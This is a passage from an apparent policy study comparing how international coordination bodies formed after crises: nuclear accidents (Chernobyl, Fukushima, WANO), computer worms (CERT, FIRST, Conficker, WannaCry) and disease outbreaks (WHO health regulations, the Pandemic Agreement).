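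The treaty's duty to report accidents covers any reactor, including those on submarines, as well as fuel plants, waste stores and radioactive cargoes. It does not cover nuclear weapons or weapons tests, and Article 3 says only that states "may" notify others of accidents involving them. Reporting would therefore be optional for an accident like the one near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, when an American bomber crashed and two of its hydrogen bombs broke open and scattered plutonium over farmland. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. Egypt cited those declarations when it ratified the treaty, according to the IAEA's published list of reservations.

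A second gap is that the country where an accident happens decides whether it is serious enough to report. Three Mile Island would probably not have qualified, because so little radiation escaped. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Researchers who compared the measurements placed the source in the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there, and no government reported one. The amounts over Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the researchers were right.

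The Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty on how governments should keep reactors safe, took much longer. Governments adopted it on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. A government has to act on a promise to report accidents only when it has one, whereas a safety treaty affects how it licenses and inspects its plants every day. Pressure for a safety treaty grew after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Several new or newly independent governments now had Soviet-designed reactors and, in the words of an NRC history, *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, were "bereft of regulatory agencies".

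The Convention covers only civil power plants on land. Each party must prepare for emergencies, make the operator responsible for safety, and have a regulator that is separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. About every three years, each government reports on its own plants, and the other parties question it at a meeting in Vienna. Like the Financial Stability Board's reviews of its members, the meetings carry no penalties.

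In 2013, after the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required owners to bring old plants closer to the standard of new ones. The United States and Russia were among those opposed. In February 2015 the parties settled for the Vienna Declaration, which calls for such improvements where they are "reasonably practicable" and is not legally binding.

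### Why Soviet operators were founding members

Chernobyl persuaded operators elsewhere that they needed a worldwide equivalent of INPO. Leaders of the nuclear utilities met in Paris in October 1987, about 17 months after the accident, and agreed to create one. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was founded in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Lord Marshall, the British electricity chief who became its first chairman, told the founding meeting, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". Nearly all of the 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants, from 31 countries, had come to sign WANO's charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

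Excluding the Soviet operators would have defeated the founders' purpose, because the reactor that failed was a Soviet design and more than a dozen others of that design were still running. Western utilities had no authority over those plants and could influence them only by getting to know the people who ran them. The utilities also had their own interests to protect, because Chernobyl had turned voters in their countries against nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a referendum in November 1987.

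Soviet operators risked little by joining. WANO's members did not compete for electricity customers, and reviewers would examine how a plant was run, not military secrets or the details of its design. The founders also divided the work among four regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London. A Soviet plant could deal mainly with the Moscow centre.

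Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had just improved enough to allow all this. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had ended their exchanges of information on reactor safety, and talks resumed only after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in November 1985, five months before Chernobyl. According to the NRC's history, American officials who toured Soviet plants in March 1987 found their hosts reluctant to cooperate formally. In Washington, a military officer at a meeting accused colleagues of ruining their grandchildren's lives by negotiating. Reagan and Gorbachev called for a safety agreement that December, and the two countries signed one on the second anniversary of the accident. If the reactor had exploded in 1982, when the exchanges were suspended, Western and Soviet operators would probably have taken much longer to form an association.

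The arrangement has since survived worse political relations. Tom Mitchell, who became WANO's chairman in 2019, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that the industry had "remained united" during his six-year term. Russian forces occupied a Ukrainian nuclear plant during that term. The Moscow centre remains open, and WANO is setting up a fifth centre in Shanghai.

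### What WANO had missed before Fukushima

WANO copied many of its programmes from INPO, as World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* notes. An international team carried out the first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. But WANO lacked some of what had made American utilities take INPO's reviews seriously. It did not grade plants, it had no joint insurer that could charge more after a bad result, and no single regulator backed it. It aimed to review each reactor only once every six years, according to the IAEA's *Operators*.

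On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The plant's operator belonged to WANO, as did every other company with a commercial nuclear plant.

In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a lecture to young nuclear professionals, WANO's managing director, George Felgate (2012), admitted that the association had concentrated on preventing accidents and paid less attention to limiting their damage. Its reviewers did not assess a plant's emergency preparations, its plans for a melting core, its storage of used fuel or its design. Fukushima's main weakness was in its design, because its sea defences were too low and most of its generators stood where the water could reach them, so even an excellent review under the rules of the time could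 have missed it.

WANO's members had ample warning that floods could disable a plant. Felgate listed a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and a tsunami at Madras in India in 2004, and complained that the industry had not made full use of such experience. He ended by asking his audience whether WANO had failed.

WANO set up a commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries in April 2011. Its Governing Board accepted the commission's recommendations in October, and members endorsed them unanimously at a meeting in Shenzhen, seven months after the accident. These were the main changes:

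- Reviews would cover emergency preparations, severe accidents, fuel storage and some aspects of design.
- WANO would review each plant every four years and each company's head office within six years.
- Plants would report events to WANO in real time.
- WANO would add a grading process, more than 30 years after the founding of INPO.

The reviews became more frequent. By 2018 each plant had one every four years, with a follow-up two years after each review, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). WANO's approach to plant design changed less. Reviewers now use general information about a plant's design, but WANO still does not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it. That task remains with national regulators, and before 2011 Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

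Another limit of real-time reporting is that the person who is supposed to report may decide to keep quiet. In February 2012, eleven months after Fukushima, a maintenance error at the Kori plant in South Korea cut off outside power to a reactor that was already shut down. One emergency generator failed to start and the other was out of service, so the reactor had no cooling for 19 minutes. The station manager hid the event from the regulator and his own company.

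### How much safer the plants became

American plants improved a great deal after 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president, Jim Ellis, gave the oil-spill commission.

| Measure for a typical American reactor | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | about 7 | none |
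| Workers' routine radiation dose | six times the 2010 level | |

Output measures reliability more than safety, although a badly run plant tends to do poorly on both. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence of safety, since each shutdown means that something went wrong and tests the cooling system.

Detailed evidence from Peach Bottom and similar cases makes it likely that INPO contributed to this, but it is difficult to say how much. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, requiring better training and control rooms. Operators gained experience, and in the 1990s electricity deregulation and mergers gave owners a stronger reason to keep their plants running. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could with banks inside and outside the Vienna Initiative.

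The reviews also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had failed to warn Three Mile Island, found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had built up over several years without INPO or the NRC catching it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised both for lax inspections and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

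The obvious measure of WANO's effect is the number of major accidents. Two happened before it was founded in 1989, in 1979 and 1986, and one has happened since, in 2011. The world's reactors had run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years by 1989 and have run for about 15,000 since. If the danger per reactor-year had never changed, each of the three accidents would have had a one-in-four chance of falling in the earlier period. The chance of at least two falling there is 3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³, or about 16 per cent, so luck alone could explain the better record since 1989. The evidence for WANO's effect is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because operators founded it in response to an accident, and any count that starts soon after a disaster is likely to look better than the years before it.

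## Computer security after the Morris worm, Conficker and WannaCry

Nuclear operators took three years after Chernobyl to found WANO. Network defenders have usually organised faster, because a few engineers who trust one another can start work by email without a treaty or a budget, but they have found it harder to keep such groups going than to start them.

### The first emergency response team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without any action by users. It spread through two flaws in common system software and through weak passwords. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It wasted much computing and staff time but did no permanent damage. GAO warned that a few changes to the program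 could have made it far more destructive.

An informal network of internet users dealt with the Morris worm, according to the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*, and most sites had cleared it within two days. But many administrators did not know whom to tell or where to find a fix, because the internet had no common contact point for security.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, financed much of the network. William Scherlis, a founder of the first response team, told Communications of the ACM that a memo on the idea of such a team existed six days after the worm. On 14 November a DARPA deputy director, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to put the team there, according to Claims Journal (2015). DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 6 December, 34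 days after the worm, though one surviving copy of the press release is dated 13 December.

DARPA could move this quickly because it was the only funder and the institute already worked for the Defense Department. The CERT answered to one agency of one government and served researchers on the internet, so it was not a coordinating body. DARPA (1988) presented it as a prototype that other groups of computer users could copy. DeHart (1989), writing for the new team, described it as a 24-hour single point of contact that would "supplement" the informal experts who had stopped the worm.

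### FIRST and its founding members

Other organisations soon copied the CERT. The Energy Department opened its own team on 1 February 1989, according to LLNL, the California weapons laboratory that hosted it. Each new team had its own users, funding and reporting rules. In October 1989 the WANK worm spread through a network that NASA shared with other research centres. According to FIRST's own history, the teams had trouble working together across languages, time zones and technical conventions, and the worm made this obvious.

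In 1990, less than 15 months later, the teams formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Its *Operational Framework* (1992) lists eleven founding members:

- from the American armed forces: the Air Force, Army and Navy teams and the Defense Communications Agency
- from NASA: the Ames and Goddard centres and the SPAN space physics network
- from other American institutions: the CERT, the Energy Department's team and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
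- from France: the French part of the SPAN network

FIRST had no companies among its founders, but by March 1993 six of its 21 member teams came from firms: DEC, Motorola, Sprint, Sun, TRW and Unisys. Four more European teams, from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic research network, had joined the French one, according to NIST's *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993).

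Companies joined FIRST as full members with a vote, something the Basel Committee and the International Energy Agency have never allowed. The Morris worm had attacked machines made by Sun and DEC, and only the maker of a system can reliably repair it for every customer. FIRST's rules also covered how members took part and handled shared information, not how companies made their products, so a company could not use its vote to weaken its own regulation. Organisations without a response team could join as liaisons, roughly what other bodies call observers.

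FIRST's framework was informal. It was not a legal entity, its members paid their own costs, and NIST supplied the secretariat. Its strictest rules concerned secrecy. Only the team that supplied a piece of information could relax the limits on sharing it, and if that team gave no instructions, nobody could pass the information on. Two members could propose expelling another, which could reply before the steering committee decided by a two-thirds vote.

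### Sponsors and site visits

In the early 1990s a newcomer to FIRST needed a nomination from one member and the votes of two-thirds of the steering committee. The current procedure, which FIRST (2023) sets out in fifteen steps, takes about seven months.

A team first finds two members willing to sponsor it, and the main sponsor must come from outside the team's parent organisation. The team then grades itself on a standard scale and must reach minimum scores on eleven points, such as whether management has given it a clear mandate. The main sponsor visits, in person or by video, and examines how the team works and whether it can keep information confidential. According to the guide by Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues (2020), these visits protect the data that members share. Both sponsors write letters of support. The secretariat and a membership committee check the application, every member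 team has a chance to object, and then the board votes.

A sponsor risks its own reputation if it recommends a newcomer carelessly. Under an earlier version of FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, sponsors also signed the newcomer's encryption keys so that other members could verify that an email came from that team.

Sponsorship can be hard to get for a team in a country with no members, because it may know nobody who can vouch for it. FIRST's secretariat can make introductions, and slides from FIRST (2018) describe funded places for up to four new teams a year. FIRST has still grown under this system, from 188 members in 41 countries in June 2007 (Houle, 2007, *FIRST*, a presentation to the Council of Europe) to 830 in 113 countries by December 2025 (Knowles, 2025, *Zyxel joins FIRST, boosting global product security role*).

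### How the Conficker Working Group blocked a worm's instructions

Conficker, the next worm that led to a new group, appeared on 21 November 2008. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, and it spread to millions of computers whose owners had not installed the patch. In January it infected computers at the British defence ministry and in the French and German armed forces.

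The main source on the response to Conficker is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Every day, each infected computer generated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them. Whoever had released the worm needed to register only one address on a day's list to send new instructions to the infected machines. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the lists, so they could calculate future addresses and register them first. They pointed the addresses at their own servers and counted the infected computers that connected.

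In late 2008 the security company FireEye had tried this against another network of infected computers, with help from Microsoft, VeriSign and others. It lost control after about two weeks because it could not afford to keep buying addresses. Cost was less of an obstacle against Conficker because most of the companies that registered the addresses did not charge the group, and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, waived its fees for the first time.

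The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malicious software, opened a mailing list on 28 January 2009, 68 days after the worm appeared. The core members met on 3 and 4 February in Atlanta, where a conference on the security of internet names happened to be taking place. On 12 February they announced the group publicly. The announcement named Microsoft and sixteen partners:

- ICANN and the companies that run internet domains: Afilias, CNNIC (China), Global Domains International, NeuStar, Public Internet Registry and VeriSign
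- security firms and researchers: Arbor Networks, F-Secure, Georgia Tech, the Internet Systems Consortium, Shadowserver, Support Intelligence and Symantec
- other companies: AOL and M1D Global

The worm's maker responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across 116 domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to help. Most agreed, although a few said their own laws forbade them to help, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Members reported they blocked every address on 1 April.

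Each computer with the new version tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses, or 1 per cent. If the group missed one address, about 10,000 of a million such computers would try it that day. If it missed one every day for a month, only about 26 per cent of the computers would have tried a missed address (1 − 0.99³⁰). Computers with the older versions tried all 250 of their addresses each day, so a single missed one could reach every such machine that was online. This is why many members thought the older versions mattered more. In March, human error left two or three of the older versions' addresses unregistered, and nearly a million computers upgraded to the new version.

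The new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, which registering web addresses could not prevent. On 8 April its maker used this method to install programs that sent spam and tried to scare users into buying fake security software.

### Personal trust and absent governments

Early members of the Conficker group usually knew someone already in it. One member told The Rendon Group that "we all knew each other", and another estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the names on the group's list would also appear on the lists of similar efforts. Recruiting through existing contacts let people share sensitive data within days, without the sponsors and site visits that FIRST requires, but it also left out useful people by accident. One researcher who had been in regular contact with members was not added to the list for more than a month, and another said that "nobody invited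 us".

Trust became harder to maintain as the group grew. By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list, and some members worried that the worm's maker was among them. The group split into six smaller teams, led by about a dozen people who had largely chosen themselves. Decisions needed consensus because members were volunteers, often from rival companies, and could leave.

Governments played a small part in this work. An FBI agent attended the Atlanta meeting, and police from several countries later read the mailing lists, but members of the US government's response team joined only in mid-March. One participant described Washington's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which overlooked the US government funding for the research institute SRI's analysis of the worm. Others complained that they gave officials information and got none back, and that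 their work appeared word for word in classified briefings without credit. That May, President Barack Obama criticised the federal government's "disorganized response to Conficker".

China's authorities were more decisive. The group had worried about getting their help, but they agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked every affected Chinese address, in some cases apparently without checking who owned it. They kept the resulting data on their own servers, and data sharing between China and the United States caused conflict.

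Members of the Conficker group disagreed about whether governments should have done more. Some thought American leadership would have politicised cooperation with other countries. Several wanted clearer law, partly because they feared competition authorities might object to rivals working together. The oil companies that advise the International Energy Agency have a legal defence for such cooperation, but the Conficker group had none.

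Most of the fifteen members The Rendon Group interviewed considered blocking the worm's maker a success. But they were judging their own work, and nobody knows whether they stopped the maker or the maker lost interest. They were more critical of the effort to clean up infected computers, which one called an "absolute failure", since at least five million remained infected. The police never identified the maker, despite Microsoft's $250,000 reward.

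### Why WannaCry produced no international body

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers and demanding payment to unlock them. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before. According to Chatham House, the worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost the British health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by registering a web address he had found in the worm's code, much as the Conficker group had registered addresses in 2009.

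After WannaCry, Britain brought its handling of cyber emergencies under central control. Internationally, governments mostly made statements. In December 2017 the United States publicly blamed North Korea for the attack, and Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand supported the accusation, which North Korea denied.

In a Chatham House study that treats WannaCry as a lesson for AI, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction or had prepared for such an event. That can only be part of the explanation, because no international institution had jurisdiction over response teams in 1989 either, and the teams formed one themselves. By 2017 the technical experts had little need for another body, because they already had FIRST and national response centres, and a fix for WannaCry was available.

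Governments had no forum for settling what states may do to one another's computers. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", with an independent organisation, partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks by states. He repeated the call two days after WannaCry began. Kingdon thought a policy window required a ready-made plan of this kind, but governments did not adopt it.

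States' interests probably explain the refusal better than the lack of an institution does. WannaCry used an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and lost, so strict rules would have constrained the accusers as well as North Korea. In June 2017, a month after the attack, UN talks among government experts on how international law applies to cyberattacks ended without agreement. An investigating body would also have needed the cooperation of the states it was likely to accuse. After Chernobyl, by contrast, the Soviet Union was willing to join a treaty on reporting accidents, partly because it did not have to admit to attacking anyone.

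Later that June a costlier attack, aimed at Ukraine, spread worldwide. It caused more than $10 billion of damage, according to *Cyber Crisis*, a 2019 guide by the Council to Secure the Digital Economy, a group of large technology and telecommunications companies. The council still wanted emergency coordination to be voluntary and led by industry.

### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, had belonged to FIRST since 2010. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying the listed foreign organisations with controlled American goods or technology without a licence. A temporary licence still allowed some dealings, including security research and telling Huawei about flaws in its products (EY, 2019). In August the department extended this licence to 18 November but removed the part covering work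 on 5G standards.

FIRST suspended Huawei in September on legal advice about the August change, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, opposed the result and told the trade publication FierceTelecom that sanctions should interfere as little as possible with people who respond to incidents. FIRST was by then an American non-profit corporation, so it had to obey US law whatever its members in 92 countries wanted. TechNode (2019) pointed out that the suspension could put Huawei's many users at risk, because FIRST members warn one another of threats.

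FIRST's secrecy probably made its legal position worse. US export rules cover technical information as well as goods, but they exempt information open to the public. The American standards organisation ANSI (2019) relied on this exemption to argue that open standards meetings with Huawei were not subject to the rules. FIRST's members exchange information in confidence, so that argument would have been hard to use. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2019), an association of companies that certifies wireless products, took a milder measure in May, when it restricted Huawei's participation in the activities that the order covered but left its membership in place.

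Washington relaxed the rules for standards work in June 2020. In August it replaced the temporary licence with a narrower but permanent permission for security research and disclosure, according to the law-firm summary *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions Aims to Close Loopholes*. Huawei did not return to FIRST. The directory of TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, lists it as a non-member since 2 September 2019, in an entry last changed in November 2025. TF-CSIRT rejected Huawei's applications for accreditation in 2020 and 2024. Huawei joined the networks of African and Islamic countries' response teams in January 2021.

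Other Chinese organisations remained in FIRST. Ransomware.live's *CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, a list updated in March 2026, takes its entries for China's national response centre, Alibaba, China Mobile and the camera maker Dahua from FIRST. The United States put Dahua on the Entity List in October 2019, so a listed company's team does not always lose its membership. Huawei faces tighter export rules than most listed companies, which may explain the difference.

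### Volunteers and paid staff

| Group | Time from trigger to founding | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| CERT | 34 days | paid staff |
| FIRST | less than 15 months | employees of member teams, with a secretariat |
| Conficker Working Group | 83 days | volunteers |

Most of the 83 days the Conficker group took to form passed before anyone tried to organise. The founders announced a working group with partners in several countries only 15 days after the mailing list began. Under FIRST's current procedure, admitting just one of those partners would take about seven months.

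The volunteers had not planned for a long campaign. Many had full-time jobs and registered addresses on nights and weekends. When The Rendon Group asked what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer effort. One person had put off a six-month analysis because the group seemed unlikely to last that long. By May 2009 the national registries were asking when they could stop, and some later stopped blocking the newest version of the worm. The effort also drew people away from other threats. One member thought that Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords, "got so big" because everyone was working on Conficker.

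Interviewees proposed a cheap remedy, a paid staff of two to five people to do the daily work while volunteers continued to do most of the rest. Some doubted that staff would have prevented the errors in March. None wanted a permanent organisation to manage every threat, since the next one would need different experts. They preferred to keep the contacts and shared tools ready and form a new group for each threat, which works only if people who know one another are still in the field and willing to help.

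Some of the group's work outlasted it because permanent organisations took it over. ICANN created a formal procedure for waiving fees during attacks, and the group's online archive, Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, refers readers to Shadowserver for current infection figures. Similarly, according to FIRST's *Press Releases* (2021), FIRST absorbed a consortium in May 2021 that large technology companies had founded in 2008 to handle flaws affecting several of them at once.

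## Disease outbreaks: international health rules after SARS and COVID-19

Any UN member can join the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, by accepting its constitution, whereas a computer security team needs sponsors to join FIRST. WHO's rules on outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, have 197 parties, more than the UN has members. No coordinating body in banking, oil, nuclear power or computer security is closer to universal membership.

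### A revision that stalled until SARS

WHO's members adopted the first version of the international health rules in 1951, to control six diseases. By the 1990s the rules covered only three (cholera, plague and yellow fever), according to Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. WHO could use only information that governments supplied, and governments had a reason to withhold it because other countries might respond to a reported outbreak by cutting trade and travel. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting at which each member state has one vote, asked WHO's staff to draft new rules, which were still unfinished in 2003.

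Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China first reported it to WHO in February 2003, and WHO issued a worldwide alert on 12 March. The epidemic infected 8,096 people in 29 countries and territories and killed 774 of them. It ended within months.

The Assembly adopted the new regulations on 23 May 2005, 803 days after the alert, and they took effect on 15 June 2007. SARS probably led governments to finish the negotiations, but the talks took about twice as long as oil importers needed to write the International Energy Agency's treaty from scratch. The health rules also covered more countries and required more of them. By 2012, every government had to be able to detect and report outbreaks, but only 33 per cent said they met the minimum requirements by 2014, according to *International Engagement Is Critical to Fighting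 Epidemics*.

### How an outbreak becomes an international emergency

The old regulations listed diseases, while the new ones cover any event that might threaten other countries, including a chemical leak or a deliberate release. Officials who learn of an unusual event ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
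4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. It must report even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza, whatever the answers. Before the Assembly adopted the rules, British researchers applied a draft of this test to 30 events from 2003 that had been important enough for the national surveillance bulletin. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) reports that 12 of the 30 would have been notifiable, including every event that the researchers thought might be an international emergency.

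National authorities have 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify WHO. WHO can also act on news reports, tips from scientists or information from other governments. It then asks the country concerned to confirm, and the country has 24 hours to reply. If the country refuses WHO's offer of help, WHO may pass what it knows to other governments. The treaty on nuclear accidents gives the International Atomic Energy Agency no comparable role.

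WHO's director-general alone decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, which was its highest alert until 2025. The director-general first consults the affected country and an emergency committee of outside experts. The country can put its case to the committee but cannot veto the declaration. WHO then issues non-binding recommendations, for example on screening travellers.

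### COVID-19: thirty days to the declaration, forty-one more to the pandemic

In May 2020 the Assembly asked for a review of the response to COVID-19. The resulting review, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), includes a detailed chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause |
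| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2020 | WHO formally asks China to verify the reports, and China gives details of 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A Chinese laboratory's sequence of the virus's genome becomes public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The emergency committee meets and splits over whether to recommend a declaration |
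| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

WHO heard of the outbreak in three ways on 31 December. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about press reports, an online alert service carried a translation of one of those reports, and WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin on the Wuhan commission's website. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government. If officials in Beijing first learned of the cases from the notices of 30 December, they had until 2 January under the regulations to assess and report them, so the press reports reached WHO before the legal deadline.

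The Panel concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. It also thought WHO could have told governments to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. It called the regulations "a conservative instrument" that held back rapid action.

Governments lost more time than WHO did. The emergency committee said on 30 January that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early. Most did little until March, and the Panel called February "a lost month". It found that many governments did not understand the threat, and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting on uncertain evidence. An earlier declaration might therefore have changed little, as the Panel acknowledged.

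In PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*, Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor at Georgetown University, accused the Panel of failing to "call out bad actors like China". The Panel had said it did not intend to assign blame, and its members included Zhong Nanshan, the Chinese doctor who had announced on television that the virus was spreading between people. This is a reason for caution about the Panel's treatment of China, but less so about its treatment of February, when the failures were in dozens of countries.

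The Panel's evidence also weakens the case for relying on inspections. By 2021, 98 countries had completed a voluntary evaluation of their preparedness, similar to the Financial Stability Board's peer reviews. Neither the scores from these evaluations nor a separate academic index, which ranked the United States first, predicted how well countries coped with COVID-19. The assessments left out political leadership and public trust, which the Panel thought mattered more than many of the things they measured.

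### The amendments of 2024

Governments responded to COVID-19 with two sets of negotiations, one to amend the International Health Regulations and one to write a new treaty. They proposed more than 300 amendments, and the World Health Assembly adopted a much shorter list on 1 June 2024.

The main addition is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting economies, or is at high risk of doing so. Governments rejected a lower alert for events that need action but are not yet emergencies. The amendments also left out the Panel's proposals to let WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and visit sites at short notice. WHO must now help countries obtain vaccines and medicines in an emergency, but the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, points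 out in *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024) that WHO's authority to do so is limited.

Amendments to the regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time, so governments do not need to ratify them. Under WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), most countries had until 19 July 2025 to reject the latest amendments, and later rejections would have no effect. The amendments took effect for most parties in September 2025.

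Eleven countries rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first. In 2022 the Assembly had shortened the time for rejecting amendments from 18 months to 10 to speed up future changes, which left some parliaments too little time. Canada has since accepted the amendments, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO.

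### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

An earlier agreement on influenza was a model for the new treaty. Laboratories around the world send influenza viruses to a network that WHO coordinates, and companies use them to develop vaccines. In late 2006 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Indonesia had not agreed to this and could not expect to afford the vaccine in a pandemic. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sharing samples.

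Her critics replied that withholding viruses endangered everyone, Indonesians included, because scientists needed them to track mutations and update vaccines. But although the regulations clearly required governments to share information, it was open to dispute whether they also covered samples. The 2009 influenza pandemic strengthened Indonesia's argument, because rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance.

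In May 2011, more than four years after Indonesia's refusal, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers give something back in two ways:

- Companies that use the network together pay half of its running costs every year, originally about $28 million.
- A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer that receives samples signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserve another 10 per cent at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

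The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts bind the companies that sign them. Manufacturers have no vote in WHO, yet they owe it money and vaccine, which is more than banks owe the Financial Stability Board or oil companies owe the International Energy Agency. The Assembly obtained these promises because the companies needed the samples. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2009, so the contracts have not been tested.

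### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, 1,937 days after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. It extends the influenza bargain to other pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their production and make the rest of the 20 per cent available at affordable prices.

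Governments could not agree on how the exchange would work, so they left it to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Unlike the amendments, the agreement binds only countries that ratify it. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two main proposals. The Africa Group wants countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible terms. Both sides accept legally binding contracts but disagree about when they should apply. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft contracts that would bind users as soon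 as they gained access. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that this would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to other sources.

Genetic sequences make this harder than the influenza bargain. Developed countries want users to be able to consult sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. With anonymous access, WHO could not tell which companies had used them. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from the published genome, without a sample from China, so a contract that applied only to recipients of samples would not have bound it.

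In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) concludes more generally that access to pathogens gives poor countries little leverage because companies can usually get the same material elsewhere. Love proposes instead imposing the obligations when a government authorises a product or a manufacturer sells it, since governments control that step. This would remove the need to trace who used which sequence. But the governments with the most control over large manufacturers are mostly those that resist strict obligations, so the proposal would still need their consent.

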